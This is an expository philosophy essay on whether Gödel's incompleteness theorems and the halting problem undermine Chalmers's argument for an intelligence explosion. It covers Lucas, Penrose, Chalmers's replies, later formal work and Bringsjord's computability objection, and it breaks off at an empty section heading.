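# Gödelian objections to Chalmers's singularity argument, and Bringsjord's reply

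## What does Chalmers argue, and where could Gödel's theorem block it?

An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent than themselves. Those machines do the same, and the process continues until machines are far more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

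A long-standing argument that machines cannot even match people comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules, if it is strong enough for elementary arithmetic, has arithmetical sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued that people can see the truth of such sentences but computers cannot, so the human mind is not a computer. If they are right, Chalmers's argument may fail at its first premise. In 2012 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made another attack on Chalmers's argument, using the related theory of computability.

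Bringsjord's paper was part of a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), the guest editor, recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the project at the closing party of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, where Chalmers had spoken on the singularity. The commentaries filled two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 contributions and counted Bringsjord among about seven wholehearted sceptics.

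### From AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The labels presuppose that intelligence is something one can compare across systems, which Chalmers grants himself for simplicity. The argument then runs:

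1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the timescale for his conclusion is also roughly "within centuries", perhaps with an extra century allowed. He chose these spans to be conservative. In 2010, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

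A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion close to trivial. If logic shows, as the Gödelian objections claim, that no computer can match a human mind, then people who have only computers to work with never had the capacity to build such a mind, and the qualification "absent defeaters" does not protect the argument.

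For premise 2, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning, and that improving the method will yield AI+. Premise 3 follows Good's reasoning that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems, so each generation can outdo the last by a significant margin. Both steps require human-level AI to come first, and Chalmers mentions Lucas and Penrose when discussing that earlier step.

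His main support for premise 1 is the emulation argument:

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- (iii) If we emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In line (i), Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. In line (ii), emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers thinks this is possible because we can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics is an emulation of the machine.

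Line (iii) is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. This sets aside the objection, held by critics such as John Searle, that a perfect imitation of a person might still understand nothing. The Gödelian objection remains because it alleges a difference in behaviour, that there is a sentence a person will assert as true and the machine never will.

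Chalmers also offers an evolutionary argument for premise 1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Commentators in the symposium objected that the history of evolution may be too complex to imitate, and that we may owe our existence to a very rare accident. Chalmers thought these worries serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, so premise 1 rests mainly on the emulation argument.

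### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of such steps, and its last line is a theorem. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves one or the other for every sentence in its language, and sound if everything it proves is true. Peano arithmetic is a standard example of a formal system, with axioms for zero, the successor function ("the next number"), addition, multiplication and mathematical induction.

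A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of instructions. Alan Turing devised it to prove that no general method decides every question of a certain kind in logic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*). The Church-Turing thesis is commonly formulated as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning anything a clerk could work out by following rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*).

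Formal systems and Turing machines match up in both directions. Given a formal system, one can program a machine to run through every finite string of symbols, check whether it is a proof, and print the last line if it is. The machine eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. Converting a machine into a formal system takes a trick due to the logician William Craig. If the machine prints the sentence A at step n, the system has the axiom "A and A and ... and A", with n copies of A. To check whether a candidate is an axiom, one counts the copies, runs the machine for that many steps, and sees whether it prints A at the last step. The resulting system proves everything the machine prints, along with whatever follows from it logically. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, remarks that without this result we could conclude nothing about Turing machines in general from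 a theorem about formal systems. The axioms Craig's trick produces need not look like anything a mathematician would recognise, though.

### Gödel's two theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theorems in the following form, which includes an improvement J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.

*First incompleteness theorem.* Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic (seven basic axioms about successor, addition and multiplication). Then there is a sentence in the language of F such that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

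*Second incompleteness theorem.* Let F be a consistent formal system that contains a little more arithmetic than that. Then F does not prove Cons(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses that F is consistent.

Gödel's proof begins by giving every sentence and every proof a code number, so that facts about what F proves become facts about numbers. One can then write an arithmetical formula Prov(x) that is true of a number exactly when it is the code of a theorem of F. From this formula one can mechanically construct a sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves the equivalence

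G(F) ↔ not Prov(the code of G(F)).

Suppose F proved G(F). Proofs can be checked mechanically, and F has enough arithmetic to do the checking, so F would also prove Prov(the code of G(F)). By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G(F) and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). In that case, no number is the code of a proof of G(F), and since G(F) is equivalent to that claim, G(F) is true.

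To show that F does not prove the negation of G(F) either, we need a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. F must not prove any false sentence of the simple form "there is a number such that ...", a condition logicians call 1-consistency. Rosser found a more elaborate sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent.

One can formalise the reasoning about G(F) inside F itself, and the result is that F proves

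Cons(F) → G(F).

The second theorem follows because if F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G(F). A machine that runs F can derive "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", and a person who knows Gödel's proof knows this too. Lucas and Penrose claim that the person can get further than the machine, but to do so the person would have to know that F is consistent.

For example, let F be Peano arithmetic. F cannot prove G(F), but we can add G(F) as a new axiom to get a stronger system, F₁, which proves G(F) in one line. Since the axioms of F are true of the natural numbers, and G(F) is true as well, F₁ is sound and therefore consistent. F₁ is still a formal system, with one more axiom, so Gödel's construction applies to it and yields a new sentence, G(F₁). This sentence differs from G(F) because its provability formula covers proofs that use the extra axiom.

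| System | Proves | Does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| F | Cons(F) → G(F) | G(F), Cons(F) |
| F₁ = F + G(F) | G(F), Cons(F) | G(F₁), Cons(F₁) |
| F₂ = F₁ + G(F₁) | G(F₁), Cons(F₁) | G(F₂), Cons(F₂) |

Adding the whole infinite series of Gödel sentences at once still produces a formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own, because a finite rule generates the series. Adding the negation of G(F) to F also produces a consistent system, since F does not prove G(F). But that system has a false axiom, so consistency does not guarantee soundness.

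### Lucas: the mind is not a machine

Lucas wrote in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and meant, as Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, later put it, to show that minds are not Turing machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, comes to this:

1. Suppose that some machine M can do everything a human mind can do.
2. M has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so the sentences that M can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
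3. Minds can do elementary arithmetic, so M can, and F contains arithmetic.
4. If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F), so M cannot produce G(F) as true.
5. F is consistent, and we know that it is. *(The step that requires knowledge of consistency.)*
6. So we know that G(F) is true.
7. So a mind can do something that M cannot, which contradicts step 1.
8. M could have been any machine, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

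The obvious reply is to build a second machine that has G(F) as an axiom. Lucas answers that the second machine has its own Gödel sentence, just as F₁ does above, and that a mind can see that this sentence is true too. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He can use a different sentence against each machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes his 1990 description of the argument as a schema for refuting whatever version of mechanism someone proposes.

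The regress doesn't harm Lucas's argument as long as step 5 holds each time it is repeated, but step 5 is the weak point. When Lucas first states the argument, he passes over this step, saying that any rational being could follow Gödel's proof and be convinced that the Gödel sentence is true. But the proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains the standard objection, and there is wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail.

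Lucas grants that there is no absolute proof that F is consistent, and that at best "we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are". If M is an accurate model of the mind, as the mechanist insists, then M is consistent if the mind is. So Lucas argues that we may assert our own consistency. He says people contradict themselves by mistake, and withdraw one of the two claims when someone points out the clash. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas a sane person will not assert just anything. The second theorem rules out a formal proof of F's consistency inside F, but still allows an informal argument from outside. These points make it reasonable to trust ourselves, but they may not amount to knowing that a particular, enormously complicated F is free of contradiction.

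Lucas denies line (i) of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine, or at least denies that a machine could account for everything the mind does. He defines "machine" more narrowly than Chalmers does. Each part must either behave as its construction and initial state determine or behave randomly within a definite number of options, so that a formal system can represent what the whole can do. A brain that ran on laws no Turing machine can compute would be a machine in Chalmers's sense but not in Lucas's. Lucas allows that people might one day build something so complicated that it answered the Gödel question correctly, but he would say they had created a mind that only looked like a machine.

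### Penrose: no computer can emulate the brain

Penrose defended a related argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers separates two arguments in the later book. The one that descends from Lucas goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method by which human mathematicians could, in principle, establish arithmetical truths.
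2. These methods are sound. Mathematicians make errors, but errors they can correct.
3. F consists of axioms and rules of inference. Mathematicians can see that each axiom is true and that each rule is valid, so they know that F is sound. *(The step that requires knowledge of soundness.)*
4. A sound system is consistent, so they know that G(F) is true.
5. F does not prove G(F).
6. So mathematicians can establish a truth that F does not prove, which contradicts step 1. No formal system captures their methods.

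Penrose refers to soundness rather than consistency, the term Lucas uses, but the difference matters little. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) explains that he needs soundness only for statements that a particular computation never halts, and that for these statements soundness is equivalent to consistency.

Without step 3, the argument still supports the conclusion that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by an algorithm they can know to be sound. Penrose observes that none of the nine commentators he was answering disputed this. But the mind could still be a computer, since its algorithm might be sound without anyone being able to tell. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but calls it very far-fetched. He thinks it would be odd if mathematicians relied on basic rules that they would find dubious when shown them. He also does not see how natural selection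 could have equipped our ancestors with an algorithm able to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, when no such question ever affected their survival. These arguments concern only plausibility, which is not enough for the strict conclusion in step 6. The other argument in *Shadows of the Mind* tries to do without step 3.

Lucas argues that a mind can do something a machine cannot, and Penrose goes on to draw a conclusion about physics. He holds that the brain's physical action gives rise to awareness and that no computation can properly simulate this action, and he looks for its source in quantum processes that physicists do not yet understand. He can accept line (i) of the emulation argument in Chalmers's sense, because a brain that depends on unusual physics still consists of law-governed parts. He rejects line (ii) if emulating a brain means simulating it on a computer,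 because he denies Chalmers's supporting claim that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. But his argument gives no reason to think that people could never build a device that uses the same non-computable physics as the brain, and Chalmers's 2010 answer relies on the possibility of such a device.

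## Does Chalmers succeed in answering Lucas and Penrose?

Chalmers has two answers to Lucas and Penrose. In his 2010 paper he grants for the sake of argument that the brain does something no computer can do, and replies that an AI need not be a computer. A footnote in the same paper points to his 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, where he argues that the Gödelian arguments fail. The 1995 answer is much better. The 2010 answer blocks the objection, but it gives up support that Chalmers needs elsewhere in his argument.

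### An AI need not be a computer

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence does not require an AI to be a computational system. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he takes the brain to be a mechanical system. Chalmers replies that Penrose's argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that people can build artificial systems that use the same processes. Such a system could behave as a person does, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

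This is a fair answer to Penrose. Gödel's theorem separates Turing machines from whatever can outdo them, regardless of whether that thing was born or built.

Chalmers's answer fits Lucas less well than Penrose. Chalmers addresses it to both men, but the idea that the brain is a mechanism with unusual physics is Penrose's. Lucas's argument shows at most that no formal system captures what a mind can do, which is compatible with the mind being a mechanism with non-computable physics. So Chalmers does answer the argument. But Lucas himself holds that minds are not mechanisms, and offering to copy the mechanism does not answer that.

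In a separate passage, Chalmers calls this position perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He associates it with a kind of Cartesian dualism, on which some aspects of the mind are nonphysical and still affect the brain and behaviour. People might be able to emulate or create such processes, but he thinks this is not obvious, and if they can't, human-level AI may be impossible. He replies that there is little evidence for such strong dualism, although he sympathises with weaker forms of dualism about consciousness. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled.

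Someone who accepts Lucas's argument will say Chalmers has left out a piece of evidence. But it would be poor evidence for dualism, since non-computable physics would explain it equally well. And if people ever built the artificial mind that Lucas allows for, Chalmers could call it an AI and continue his argument.

### What the answer costs

In the same passage Chalmers gives this answer to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Unlike Penrose's objection, Dreyfus's is easy to accommodate, because the alternative he allows, a network of simple neuron-like units, runs on ordinary computers.

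Line (ii) of the emulation argument is that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain before long. If Penrose is right, no computer can simulate the brain's microphysics closely enough, so line (ii) has to mean that people will build a physical device with the same non-computable processes. Chalmers supports line (ii) partly by appeal to the record of science, in which our ability to understand and simulate biological machines keeps growing with no apparent limit. But non-computable physics in the brain would limit what computers can simulate. To build such a device, physicists would first have to find the theory Penrose is looking for, and engineers would then have to learn to use it. This might happen within centuries. But to support line (ii), Chalmers needs a reason to think we will be able to build the device before long, and having no reason to deny that we can build it isn't enough.

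The evolutionary argument is less vulnerable to the Gödelian objection because it does not mention computation. If brains use non-computable processes, evolution produced them without foresight, and people might be able to do so too. But Chalmers ended up giving this argument only a secondary role.

The objection also weakens premise 2, the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers lists four ways to create AI: brain emulation, direct programming (which he doubts will succeed), machine learning and artificial evolution. Emulation on its own does not clearly lead to AI+, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. So he relies on the claim that if AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it, and people can then improve the process. If Penrose is right, this fails for software on ordinary computers. The learning process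 would have to run on the new kind of device, and our experience of improving programs is little evidence of whether that would work. Chalmers's fallback, running emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters, also assumes that emulations are something like software.

Chalmers could try to defend the ordinary routes to AI by arguing that approximation is enough. An emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and AI only has to match an average human, who never thinks about Gödel sentences. Penrose would reject this because he thinks that understanding in general is non-computable, and that natural selection favoured it long before anyone did mathematics. But his logical argument concerns only mathematical truths, so this wider claim needs separate support.

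### Can we check the system that describes us?

Chalmers has to accept these drawbacks only if Penrose is right. In the 1995 review he asks what we should expect if some sound formal system F captured human reasoning. By Gödel's theorem, F could not prove its own consistency, so we should expect to be unable to see that F is consistent. Chalmers finds nothing paradoxical in this. F might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason to think that people can judge the consistency of every system someone shows them.

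Other critics, including the computer scientist Drew McDermott, replied that mathematicians make errors, which suggests that the system describing us may not be sound. Chalmers does not rely on this reply because he thinks it concedes too much. If unsoundness were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, there would be parts of our arithmetical ability that no sound formal system could duplicate, and he finds that implausible.

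Chalmers grants that we are sound and asks how we could learn that F is sound. We could do so by learning that F describes us and combining this with our trust in our own soundness. We will not learn by introspection which formal system we are. We might learn it from brain science, but then we would be using information from outside F, and F plus that information can prove G(F) without contradiction.

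Penrose's own argument relies on inspecting F's axioms and rules. Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's trick turns this simulation into axioms and rules, but they may be as hard to understand as the original program. Chalmers answers that mathematicians need not find such rules dubious, since the rules may be too complex for anyone to assess.

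Penrose (1996) replies that we have no good reason to expect such an unrecognisable algorithm to exist, unless we already believe that nature made mathematicians by computational means. Like his other arguments against an unknowable algorithm, this one concerns only plausibility.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, makes the point more sharply. Let R be the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Peano arithmetic with R as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if R is true. Nobody knew whether R was true when Koellner wrote, and any open problem of the same logical form would serve as well. Someone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could solve all such problems. No Turing machine can do that, so to assume that people can is to assume the conclusion.

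Koellner then asks whether some better argument might succeed. He considers an idealised human mind and grants Lucas and Penrose generous principles about what it can prove. It can prove every truth of elementary logic, and whatever follows from things it can prove. Everything it can prove is true. If it can prove something, it can prove that it can. To these he adds Peano arithmetic and a standard theory of truth. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had established how three versions of mechanism fare under these principles:

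| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine of which the ideal mind knows this | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

So the ideal mind could be a machine, and could know that it is one, as long as it does not know which machine it is. These principles alone therefore cannot prove that the mind is not a machine. Koellner thinks they cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assume, though he hedges slightly because neither man states all his assumptions. The result is very close to what Chalmers had said informally, and I think it shows that Penrose's first argument fails as a proof.

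### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers considers another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more novel and interesting, though most commentators missed it. It does not require anyone to inspect F or to discover which system they are. Let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly what I can establish by mathematical reasoning.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Whatever I can establish is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On our supposition the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
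4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. By steps 1 to 4, I have established the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true".
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, so F proves this conditional.
7. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
8. So I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, none captures what I can establish.

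The ingenious part of the argument is getting the larger system F′ to prove its own Gödel sentence, not just that of the smaller system F, which one would expect. Chalmers's version starts from "I know that I am F", so it concludes only that I cannot know which system I am. He thought even this would threaten AI, because it would stop us from finding out empirically which system we are. Penrose replied that supposing "I am F" is enough, as in the steps above, and that this gives a stronger conclusion.

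### A contradiction without machines

Chalmers thinks the error is in step 2, where I rely on knowing that I am sound. He argues that this knowledge leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine. The argument adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb, and Chalmers credits Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators, with suggesting it.

Write B(A) for "the system believes A", and ⊢ A for "the system can unassailably assert A". Chalmers's conditions are:

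- (1) If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A).
- (2) ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C).
- (3) ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A)).
- (4) ⊢ not B(false).

By condition (1), a system that can assert something can also assert that it believes it. Condition (2) attributes to the system the knowledge that it can draw simple inferences, and condition (3) amounts to knowledge of condition (1). Condition (4) is the assertion of its own consistency. If the system can also do Peano arithmetic, Gödel's construction yields a sentence D that is equivalent to "the system does not believe D". A slightly shortened version of Chalmers's derivation runs:

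- (5) ⊢ D ↔ not B(D), by construction.
- (6) ⊢ B(D) → B(not B(D)), from (5), (1) and (2).
- (7) ⊢ B(D) → B(B(D)), from (3).
- (8) ⊢ B(D) → B(false), because by (6) and (7) the system would believe both B(D) and its negation.
- (9) ⊢ not B(D), from (8) and (4).
- (10) ⊢ D, from (9) and (5).
- (11) ⊢ B(D), from (10) and (1).
- (12) ⊢ B(false), from (11) and (8), which contradicts (4).

This is the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem, with belief in place of provability in a formal system. It does not assume that a computer could generate the system's beliefs. Penrose derives a contradiction from several assumptions and rejects the assumption that I am F. Chalmers shows that a similar contradiction arises without that assumption, so Penrose is not justified in singling it out. Chalmers would give up condition (4) instead. He concludes that we may be sound, but we cannot know unassailably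 that we are.

The criticism of Penrose does not depend on that last choice, because his argument uses all four conditions, at least tacitly. If they are jointly inconsistent, the argument fails whichever one we reject.

### Penrose's reply

Penrose finds it hard to believe that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods of proof. He thinks the contradiction comes from letting a system hold beliefs about every kind of sentence, much as talk of a set of all sets leads to paradox. He would restrict the system's assertions to what he calls P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. Gödel sentences are P-sentences.

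He describes a system that trusts itself without contradiction. It asserts all true P-sentences and nothing else. In its "internal musings" it may reflect that all its assertions are true. The sentence D is not a P-sentence, so the system never asserts it, and Chalmers's derivation cannot start. No computer could be this system, but it shows that self-trust need not be inconsistent.

Penrose is right about that much. Koellner's principles support him on this point, since they allow the ideal mind to know that whatever it can prove is true. They avoid contradiction because their language cannot express a sentence like D. So Chalmers goes too far when he concludes that we cannot know that we are sound. The contradiction he derives may instead come from unrestricted self-reference.

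But the restriction also blocks Penrose's own argument, as Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* for the weaker restriction to arithmetical sentences. Step 3 fails because, if we know only that F's P-sentences are true, F might still prove a falsehood of another kind, such as "if I am F, then 0 = 1". Adding the axiom "I am F" would then yield 0 = 1, so F′ need not be sound. Step 6 fails because the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" is about what I can establish, so it is not a P-sentence, and a system that matches only my P-sentences need not prove it. Penrose can keep the insight among the musings without causing a paradox, but then F′ cannot use it.

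### Later formal work

By 2006 it was commonly agreed that the second argument is inconclusive, but Lindström observed in *Remarks on Penrose's "New Argument"* (2006) that it was less clear exactly why. Stern argues that it relies on a naive notion of truth or provability. In his reconstruction, the argument assumes that whatever the mind can prove is true, and that the mind can prove whatever the argument has established. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown in the early 1960s that these two principles are inconsistent when they apply to all sentences. Stern credits Chalmers with noticing the problem in Penrose's case. Stern also tries versions with an explicit notion of truth, including one that limits where the principles apply, and finds that the assumptions remain inconsistent.

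*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) instead formalizes Penrose's argument in DTK, a system designed to avoid the paradoxes. DTK allows statements about the truth and provability of sentences that themselves mention truth and provability, but it guarantees the usual rules only for "determinate" sentences, which include all of arithmetic and exclude the paradoxical sentences. Koellner proves that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. He also considers Gödel's claim that either no machine matches the mind in mathematics or there are mathematical questions the mind can never settle. DTK proves this disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half. These results concern one theory of truth, though Koellner gives reasons to think that plausible alternatives would not help Penrose.

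In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend the two steps that Koellner rejects, by interpreting the relevant formulas as being about arithmetic, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they argue that no formal system matches the ideal mind exactly. If a system matches it in arithmetic, the mind can know some other determinate sentence that the system cannot prove. In DTK, such a sentence has to involve notions like truth or knowability. They stress that this difference does not make the mind superior, and that a machine might prove arithmetical sentences no human could know, in which case people could not know that the machine was consistent. A machine that differed from us in that way would not undermine Chalmers's argument.

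Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, gives a formal proof that the mind is not a machine. It uses a theory of truth called KF and the liar sentence L ("L is not true"). Suppose that a machine using classical logic proves exactly what the mind can prove. The machine proves every classical tautology, including "L or not L". So the mind can prove "L or not L" too, and it is true. In KF a true disjunction has a true half, but either half being true leads to a contradiction. KF therefore implies that "L or not L" is not true, so the mind cannot prove it. The machine here proves something the mind cannot, which is the reverse of what Lucas argued. KF also proves some sentences that it proves to be untrue, and it cannot prove that "the mind is not a machine" is true.

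In the most recent challenge, *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert originally intended. The proof has two parts. The first is a computable procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1. The second is a single proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the procedure always works. Together they do not prove the single sentence Cons(F), "no number encodes such a derivation", which remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic, as Gödel showed.

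Artemov's claim that the result dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument seems too strong, because Lucas and Penrose claim that people can assert Cons(F) or G(F) as a single sentence, and F still cannot prove either. The result does weaken the intuitive contrast between a person who can trust their own reasoning and a machine that cannot. It also suggests a modest kind of self-trust that Chalmers's derivation does not rule out, since condition (4) is a single general sentence and Artemov's proof supplies its instances one at a time.

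All these theorems concern an extremely idealised mind. Koellner's ideal mind knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The emulation argument is about actual brains, which make mistakes and stop working after a few decades. Penrose allows that it may seem "not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how they then get as close to that ideal as they do. It is a good question, but a computer can approximate a non-computable ideal without contradiction, and Chalmers's emulation only has to approximate it.

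## Can a Turing-level machine lead to superintelligence?

Bringsjord's main argument, in his symposium paper *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), compares machines with the machines they could build, rather than with people as Lucas and Penrose do. It could therefore succeed even if every human mind were a computer.

Bringsjord classifies machines by the functions they can compute. Turing-level machines, his class M2, compute what Turing machines can compute. Super-Turing machines, his class M3, compute functions that no Turing machine can, which is known as hypercomputation. In Chalmers's summary, the argument comes to this:

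1. AI is in M2.
2. AI++ would be in M3.
3. Machines in M2 cannot create machines in M3.
4. So we can never get from AI to AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises is false.

Which of Chalmers's premises fails depends on whether AI+ is in M2 or M3. If it is in M2, it cannot create AI++, so the third premise is false. If it is in M3, AI cannot create it, so the second premise is false. The qualification "absent defeaters" does not avoid this objection, just as it does not avoid the Gödelian ones.

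Bringsjord also argues, secondarily, that people are in M3 and AI can never match them. His main argument does not depend on that claim, but it fails if people supply whatever the machines lack.

### What can a program that writes programs compute?

Step 3 relies on the halting problem. Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts to 100 stops, and a program that searches for an odd number divisible by 2 does not. The halting problem is to say, for any program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. No Turing machine can do this for every case:

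1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D asks H whether P stops when it runs on its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D, so there is no such program as H.

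Let h(P, x) be 1 if P stops on x and 0 if it does not. A machine that computes h is in M3. Logicians have described such machines in theory. An infinite-time Turing machine, for example, can finish infinitely many steps and then continue, so it could run P on x, set a flag if P stops, and check the flag after those steps.

Suppose that an ordinary program A could write a program B that computes h. We could then build a program C that runs A until it has written B, and then runs B on whatever question we ask. A Turing machine can run any program it has the text of, so C is an ordinary program too. But no ordinary program can compute h, so A cannot write B. The same reasoning applies to a chain of programs in which each writes the next, because C can run the whole chain first. It also applies to programs that learn or rewrite themselves, as long as a Turing machine could have generated their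 data.

Even an endless series of improvements does not produce a machine that solves the halting problem. Suppose generation k runs a program P for k steps, then answers "stops" if P has stopped and "runs forever" otherwise. For any given P, every generation after some point answers correctly. But generation k is wrong about every program that takes more than k steps to stop, and there is no general way to tell when the answer for a program has become final.

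Step 3 is therefore correct if "create" means "write a program for". Chalmers rejects step 2 in his first reply and this narrow meaning of "create" in his second.

### Does superintelligence require a super-Turing machine?

Chalmers replies first that computational class does not determine intelligence. If humans are in M2, then so are mice and apes, yet an ordinary person is far more intelligent than a mouse or an ape, and Einstein was more intelligent still. Bringsjord does not show that even the cleverest people come near the most that a machine in M2 could achieve, so AI+ and AI++ may both be in M2. Chalmers adds that equating intelligence with computational class departs so far from the ordinary notion of intelligence that the result has no bearing on his argument.

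This reply is strong because Chalmers defines AI++ as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the gap between mouse and human fits within M2, we would need a special reason to think that another gap of the same size does not.

One possible reason comes from the Church-Turing thesis. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) explains that some experts consider human-level intelligence special because, under the thesis, an idealised person with unlimited resources is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. If people are already at the top of M2, anything more intelligent must be in M3, and step 2 follows.

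But the equivalence assumes unlimited time and paper, and that someone has given the person the right rules to follow. On those terms, an average person can compute anything Einstein could, and so can a cheap laptop with unlimited memory. If universality meant that nothing could be more intelligent than Einstein, it would also mean that Einstein was no more intelligent than the average person.

Step 2 also has a more general problem. Any intelligence test with a maximum length has finitely many possible questions, and one could in principle list a good answer to each. A Turing machine can store any finite list, so some Turing machine passes the test, however hard it is. Similarly, some Turing machine could match everything a superintelligence might do in its first thousand years, if the superintelligence's senses have finite precision. An M3 machine would behave differently from every Turing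 machine only over an unlimited range of questions.

Such a list would be far too large for anyone to compile. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rightly argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that computability alone cannot rule out a machine passing the Turing test, so anyone who claims that a machine cannot pass has to talk about complexity, meaning how much time and memory the task takes. He also passes on the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for the test might exist but take exponential resources to find.

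Kalai's suggestion points to a better argument than Bringsjord's: AI++ may be possible in M2 but too hard for AI to find. Other sceptical arguments also need to be restated in terms of difficulty. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that surprisingly many of them reduce to claims about what a system can learn, even when they seem to be about uncomputability. But a claim about difficulty needs evidence about search and learning, which the halting problem does not provide.

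Bringsjord could defend step 2 much more easily if people were in M3, since a machine far more intelligent than people would presumably be in M3 too. But his main argument would then depend on his secondary one and lose its chief advantage over those of Lucas and Penrose.

### Could a computer build something that is not a computer?

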